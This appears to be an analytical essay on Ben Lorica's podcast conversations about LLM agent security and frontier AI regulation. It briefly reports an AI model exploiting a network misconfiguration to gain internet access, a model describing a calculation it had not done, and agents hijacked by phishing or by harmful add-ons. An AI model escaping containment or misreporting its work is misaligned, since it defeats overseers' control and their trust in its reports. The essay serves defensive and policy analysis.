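Steve Wilson of Exabeam, the guest on 18 December 2025, leads the OWASP GenAI Security Project. Lorica presents the interview as a discussion of practical realities in *The Developer's Guide to LLM Security*. The project began in May 2023 as a list of the ten biggest risks, including leaks of sensitive information and tampering with training data. IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond 'Top 10'* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the project had more than 600 contributing experts from over 18 countries and was publishing checklists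 and broader guidance. Because hundreds of specialists agree on the list, it is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it does not measure how often each problem occurs.

Wilson later told The Application Security Podcast that a simple phishing attack had "hacked" his own AI assistant, and argued that agents behave more like people than like traditional software. The comparison is useful because companies already limit the damage a deceived employee can do. But training staff to recognise fraud gives only partial protection, and the same is probably true of training models.

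Two guests named Jason Martin discussed agents within a month of each other. Jason Martin of Permiso Security appeared on 29 January 2026. Category Visionaries' *Jason Martin, Co-Founder and Co-CEO of Permiso Security* describes him as a founder with a quarter-century in security and his company as one that detects misuse of accounts in cloud systems. Jason Martin of HiddenLayer followed on 26 February. Lorica said this Martin "returns", which could suggest the January guest, but Lorica's earlier episode *Beyond Guardrails* had introduced a Jason Martin of HiddenLayer. One man is unlikely to have run Permiso while working as a researcher at HiddenLayer.

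Permiso's Martin spoke about securing agents as they spread through companies, and Lorica, in *The Rise of the Machine Identity*, emphasized identity, meaning which account an agent uses and what that account may do. If an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments borrows an accountant's login, for example, the records cannot show which of them made a payment, and blocking the agent also locks out the accountant. If the agent has its own account, the company can let it read invoices and draft payments but not send money. If its passwords or keys expire within an hour, a stolen one soon stops working. A person should approve each payment in the bank's own system, which shows the real recipient and amount, rather than rely on the agent's summary. These measures work even when the model accepts a false invoice, because they don't depend on its judgment.

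### OpenClaw

HiddenLayer's Martin discussed OpenClaw, a free personal assistant with few such limits that connects to a user's messages, files and other applications. In *Securing the "YOLO" Era of AI Agents*, Lorica called it "entirely vibe-coded", meaning that its maker had AI write the code, and noted that it had 180,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share software. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so the figure shows interest rather than how many people run it.

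Independent reporting soon supported the concern. Krebs on Security (2026) quoted a researcher who had found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed on the internet in March. An intruder could read months of private messages and change what the owner saw, for example by hiding a message. The same researcher showed that an attacker could spread harmful code through ClawHub, a public collection of add-ons. This is stronger evidence than a security company's warning because the researcher demonstrated the weaknesses on a real product, but it doesn't show how many owners were harmed.

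Krebs on Security describes careful isolation as a core principle of securing agents. An owner can run the assistant on a separate machine or in a sealed-off part of one, with copies of only the files it needs and no access from the public internet. A separate email account keeps years of old messages out of reach. Add-ons need the same review as any other software from strangers, and the owner should install a fixed version so that a later update cannot quietly change it. Records of the agent's actions belong on another system, because an intruder who controls the assistant can alter what it displays. People install a personal assistant because it can reach everything, so each of these limits makes it less convenient.

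### Monitoring agents

On 22 January 2026, Lorica interviewed Lior Gavish, technology chief and co-founder of the monitoring software company Monte Carlo Data, about how to tell from records that an agent has gone wrong. In *Why Traditional Observability Falls Short for AI Agents*, Lorica described a shift from monitoring data to monitoring agents.

*You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), published by CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, gives a similar account from engineers who run agents. Ordinary monitoring checks whether a service is running, how fast it responds and whether it reports errors. An agent can pass all three checks while repeating the same request, running up a large bill or producing plausible work that is slightly wrong. If an agent takes 20 steps per task and each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a subtle mistake, about 18 per cent of tasks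 will contain at least one, and these mistakes may not trigger an alarm.

The engineers therefore also ask why a task cost so much, why the agent kept calling the same tool, and whether it did what it reported. Answering the last question requires comparing the agent's report with the systems it was supposed to change. If the invoice agent reports that it has drafted a payment, the bank's records should contain the draft. The agent's written reasoning can't replace this check, because Haiku described a calculation it had not done.

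## Lorica's own statements on regulation and AI risk

Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely and is wary of new regulation, as he discloses at the start of his article *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2 November 2026). By default, he would govern AI applications through each sector's existing laws. But in the same article he also supports several new duties for frontier labs, so he is more open to regulation than his disclosure suggests.

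The quick takes with the investor Evangelos Simoudis are the other main source for his views. Most are about business, such as robotaxis, layoffs and the cost of data centres, and regulation is usually one segment among several.

### Regulating models or their uses

On 6 September 2025 Lorica and Simoudis discussed whether governments should oversee foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products, or write separate rules for each field that uses them. The description of The Data Exchange's *Why China's Engineering Culture Gives Them an AI Advantage* (2025) mentions the debate without giving either man's position. Lorica favored sector rules in his article fourteen months later, but it is unclear whether Simoudis agrees.

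The best argument for sector-specific rules is that the harm depends on the use. The same model can write a birthday poem, which needs no regulator, or summarise a patient's medicines, where a mistake can kill someone. A health regulator already knows which mistakes with medicines are dangerous and has the power to act on them.

On the other side is the argument for guardrails on the model and its developer. A bank, a hospital and a school may all build on one model, and none of them can repair a fault that affects all three. *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter from the time of GPT-4, sets out the case for such guardrails. It accepts that existing laws often cover particular uses, but argues that general-purpose systems are becoming powerful enough to make those laws insufficient.

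Some dangers also arise before a model has any users. Lorica's article describes an internal OpenAI model that exploited a network misconfiguration in September 2026 to gain limited internet access. No hospital or bank was using the model, so a law about medical or financial AI would not have applied. This is a serious problem for a purely sector-based approach, and Lorica in effect acknowledges it when he calls for security requirements on training.

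*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a third option, regulating large AI developers as companies. Such a rule can cover what a lab does during training without listing every use of the finished model, but it may not cover a small company with a dangerous model. Most of the measures Lorica supports are duties on labs, so they fit this option better than his stated default.

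### Company committees and unapproved tools

The quick take of 18 April 2026 was about friction between company committees and shadow IT. In the description, Lorica calls shadow IT "innovation", which hints at some sympathy for staff who adopt tools without approval.

Suppose a committee meets once a month and decides five requests, while staff submit fifteen. After six months, sixty requests are waiting, and a new one will take a year. An employee who wants help with a report this week will probably open a personal chatbot account without telling anyone, so the committee won't know about the AI use it was supposed to control.

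SANS, which trains security staff, advises sorting requests into traffic-light categories by their actual risk and letting people experiment freely with public information. If ten of the fifteen monthly requests involve only public information, the committee can approve those quickly and keep up with the other five. As a rule of thumb, SANS also suggests that security teams approve 60 per cent of routine requests, because refusing most of them drives staff to hidden tools, but the exact figure matters less than sorting requests by risk.

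There is still a good argument for committees. The employee saves time, but the company pays if customer records leak. The company also can't switch off a tool it doesn't know it has, which rules out the quick containment that Burt recommends. Six months earlier, in the description of the October 2025 quick take, Lorica had listed "cross-functional ownership" among the traits that separate leading companies from the rest. So the two men had at least discussed shared responsibility as a strength, though companies can organise it without a slow committee.

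### The Navier-Stokes dispute

The September 2025 episode also covered protecting intellectual property in training data. A year later, the concern was what users type into a model. The Data Exchange's *When Everyone Is 10x More Productive, No One Is* (2026), recorded on 11 September, opens with an argument among mathematicians over the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Lorica had taken courses from people who worked on the problem.

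In his account, rumours that Anthropic was working on the problem seem to have prompted OpenAI to try as well. In fact, a mathematician employed by Anthropic was working on it with another at New York University's Courant Institute, using models from both companies. OpenAI then applied a huge amount of computing power and solved a much stronger version than the pair had. The pair had chosen a fairly uncommon approach, and OpenAI's solution seemed to take a similar one, so some people suspected that OpenAI had read the pair's prompts and continued from there. Lorica said there was "no smoking gun".

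That is a fair reading of the evidence he described. Suppose a reader initially sees a 1 per cent chance that OpenAI used the prompts, and thinks one independent team in ten would have picked this line of attack anyway. If using the prompts would certainly have led OpenAI to it, the match raises the odds tenfold, to a chance of about 9 per cent. This justifies asking OpenAI questions, but it is far from proof. The match could also have an innocent explanation. Mathematicians talk to each other, and OpenAI's models, which the pair were using, could have made the same suggestion to both teams.

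Simoudis found the incident fascinating for its implications, and first noted that the researchers had said they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for part of the work. Lorica replied that this was "the whole point". He was interested in whether customers should have some assurance that their work with a model stays private.

A provider's employees could read a customer's prompts, or the company could train on them, and a later model might then offer the customer's idea to a competitor. A contract can forbid both, but the customer can't easily check. If the customer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the prompts never reach the developer. Lorica connected the dispute to this practice, saying that people were starting to use open-weight models more, and on their own clusters, to protect intellectual property.

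Simoudis put more weight on cost when the subject came up again seven weeks later. He said companies were under pressure to spend less and usually looked first at smaller proprietary models. Some were also experimenting with open-weight models, including Chinese ones, which they wanted to run on their own premises to keep their data there. Lorica still saw companies as reluctant to use the Chinese models. Both men gave impressions without figures, so it is hard to know how many companies have changed models over privacy alone.

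The September conversation also covered whether people should have to understand and defend work that an AI system did for them, in a segment titled "If You Can't Explain It, Did You Really Do It?" For a company this is partly a safety matter, because an employee who can't explain a piece of work is unlikely to notice what is wrong with it.

### American and Chinese fears

A later segment of the same episode is titled "America Fears Superintelligence. China Fears Something Else." It lasts about two and a half minutes, judging by the time markers. The description mentions only "differing U.S. and Chinese approaches to AI risk" and does not name the Chinese fear. Earlier in the episode, the two men discussed "involution", a Chinese term for competition so intense that everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. That may be the fear in the title, but the description connects involution with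 the prospects of Western office workers.

The contrast in the title matters for regulation because it bears on an argument about whether America can slow AI development. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing that America must slow down to avoid losing control of AI, but can't unless China does, and China won't. If Chinese leaders don't fear superintelligence, the claim that China won't slow down looks sound.

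Events two months after the episode weakened it somewhat. In mid-November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Chinese labs are still openly pursuing self-improvement, and one, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

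### The October debate on frontier labs

Lorica and Simoudis recorded their next conversation on regulation on 30 October 2026, the week Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale. The last segment is titled "Can We Really Regulate AI?" According to the description of Lorica's *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?* (2026), the two "debate" independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents, and restrictions on AI self-improvement, but the description doesn't specify who took which side.

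Lorica's November article came out three days after the recording, and the episode's page links to it. The article covers all three measures and several more, so it is a good guide to his side of the debate, though he may have put things differently on air. It gives no indication of what Simoudis thinks.

| Proposal | Lorica's view in the article |
|---|---|
| Pause recursive self-improvement, or ban superintelligence | Doubtful without a clear, enforceable definition |
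| Evaluate internal models before they help to build their successors | Practical in principle, but who decides? |
| Require three to nine months of public use before a model does internal research | Less convinced |
| Allow short delays to finish safety tests | A reasonable compromise |
| Set security requirements for training, and monitor for unauthorised agent activity | In favour |
| Report serious incidents involving internal models | In favour, with open questions about publication |
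| Give independent evaluators access to internal models | In favour |
| Hold named decision-makers accountable and protect staff who raise concerns | Reasonable |
| Make insurance compulsory | Interesting, but hard to price |
| Forbid labs to supply certain uses, such as military applications | Sceptical |

### Limits on self-improvement

Lorica distinguishes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces further improvements, from a single, bounded improvement. If a lab needs ten months to build each generation of a model, and a coding agent makes the work 20 per cent faster once, each later generation takes a little over eight months. If every generation makes the work on the next one 20 per cent faster, the fifth takes less than five months, and the time keeps shrinking.

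In practice, the two are hard to tell apart as they happen. Lorica asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a definition, he isn't sure what the ban would prohibit.

The best reply is that a law could avoid the term by requiring an outside check before a model above some level of ability may change training code or start large training runs. Labs could show compliance from their own access records. Regulators already work with loose standards elsewhere, such as the FTC's "reasonable" security. This doesn't fully answer Lorica, because a lab could stay under the limit by dividing the work among smaller models or runs. But his objection is much stronger against a total ban than against a rule about access.

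Lorica objects on different grounds to making labs release a model to the public for months before using it in their own research. He argues that public use may not reveal what the model would do with a lab's research tools and training systems. Supporters can reply that thousands of outsiders find faults that a lab misses, and that the public learns what a lab's best models can do before the lab uses them to build stronger ones. Both are real benefits, but neither addresses the risk Lorica raises. The rule would also push a lab to release a model that it might have been better to withhold.

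Lorica says coordinated slowdowns raise questions about competition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had answered the usual version of this worry in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argue that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work, so it would be smaller for a lab that can improve its own models.

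### Security and independent testing

Lorica considers security during training the least controversial area, and calls much of it "basic hygiene". After the September incident, OpenAI paused some training and strengthened its safeguards. Its approach includes cutting off live internet access, adding several layers of isolation, and using its strongest models to test the defences. Lorica accepts that researchers need realistic settings to test dangerous abilities, particularly in hacking, but doesn't think this need justifies unrestricted access to outside systems.

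His one hesitation is that publishing the details of an incident could help attackers. Software companies handle this by first telling the people who need to know, then publishing once the flaw is fixed. An AI lab could likewise report an incident to a regulator within days and to the public some months later.

California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The October debate about mandatory disclosure was therefore partly about whether to extend what these states had begun.

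Lorica doesn't want AI labs to evaluate their own work, and he expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough experts to do it. He likes the access Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit evaluator whose researchers can work at Anthropic much as employees do. Private testing firms are another possibility, but he worries that they would behave like the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which took fees from banks and gave top grades to risky mortgage securities. He would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests the safety of electrical goods and other products.

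Lorica's proposal needs good standards at least as much as it needs independent firms. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories for its tests too, so the source of the money can't be the whole difference between those tests and AI testing. It helps that the laboratory's standards are public and that a second laboratory can repeat a test on a toaster and get the same result. AI testing has few public standards or repeatable tests so far, and a model may behave differently when someone rewords a question.

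He adds that credible assessments would help technology chiefs compare models and insurers assess risk. Both tasks matter to his usual audience.

### Liability, insurance and banned uses

Lorica asks how anyone can tell whether an AI product harmed someone because of a fault in the model or a mistake by the company that deployed it. Courts face similar questions about cars, where a part from one company may fail in a vehicle built by another. One solution is to let the victim recover damages from either company and have the two companies divide the cost between them. That protects the victim, but a small deployer could go bankrupt over a fault it had no means of finding.

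Insurance is harder because insurers have little history to base prices on. A firm that expects one loss of $1 billion in a thousand years of cover would need $1 million a year in premiums to break even. If the true rate is one in a hundred, it needs $10 million, and it can't tell from existing records which rate is right. The US Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. It required plants to buy private cover and had the government take on losses above that, up to a limit. The same arrangement could get an AI insurance market started, but taxpayers would carry the worst risks, and labs would have less reason to avoid them.

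Lorica's argument against banning certain uses is less convincing. He distinguishes regulating a specific application from prohibiting whole categories of customers, and doubts that blanket restrictions would gain much support. A ban on selling to the military would prohibit a category of customers, but his other example, workplace surveillance, is an application. An employer forbidden to use AI for surveillance could still buy the same model to answer customers' emails. His own preference for regulating uses seems to allow that kind of ban.

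He also doesn't think labs should write their own rules, although regulators will need their technical help. He gives no example, but a recent one appears in Merchant (2026), *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, which cites a Politico report on a bill that Anthropic had been showing to federal lawmakers in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Merchant calls the bill a bad joke. A regulator might struggle to prove that a danger is imminent before it happens, though a high threshold protects labs from arbitrary orders.

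Other companies have been less specific. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found varied proposals that lacked clear rules. Lorica thinks the proposals he reviewed may be hard to turn into law, though he wouldn't be surprised if some became loyalty tests in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary.
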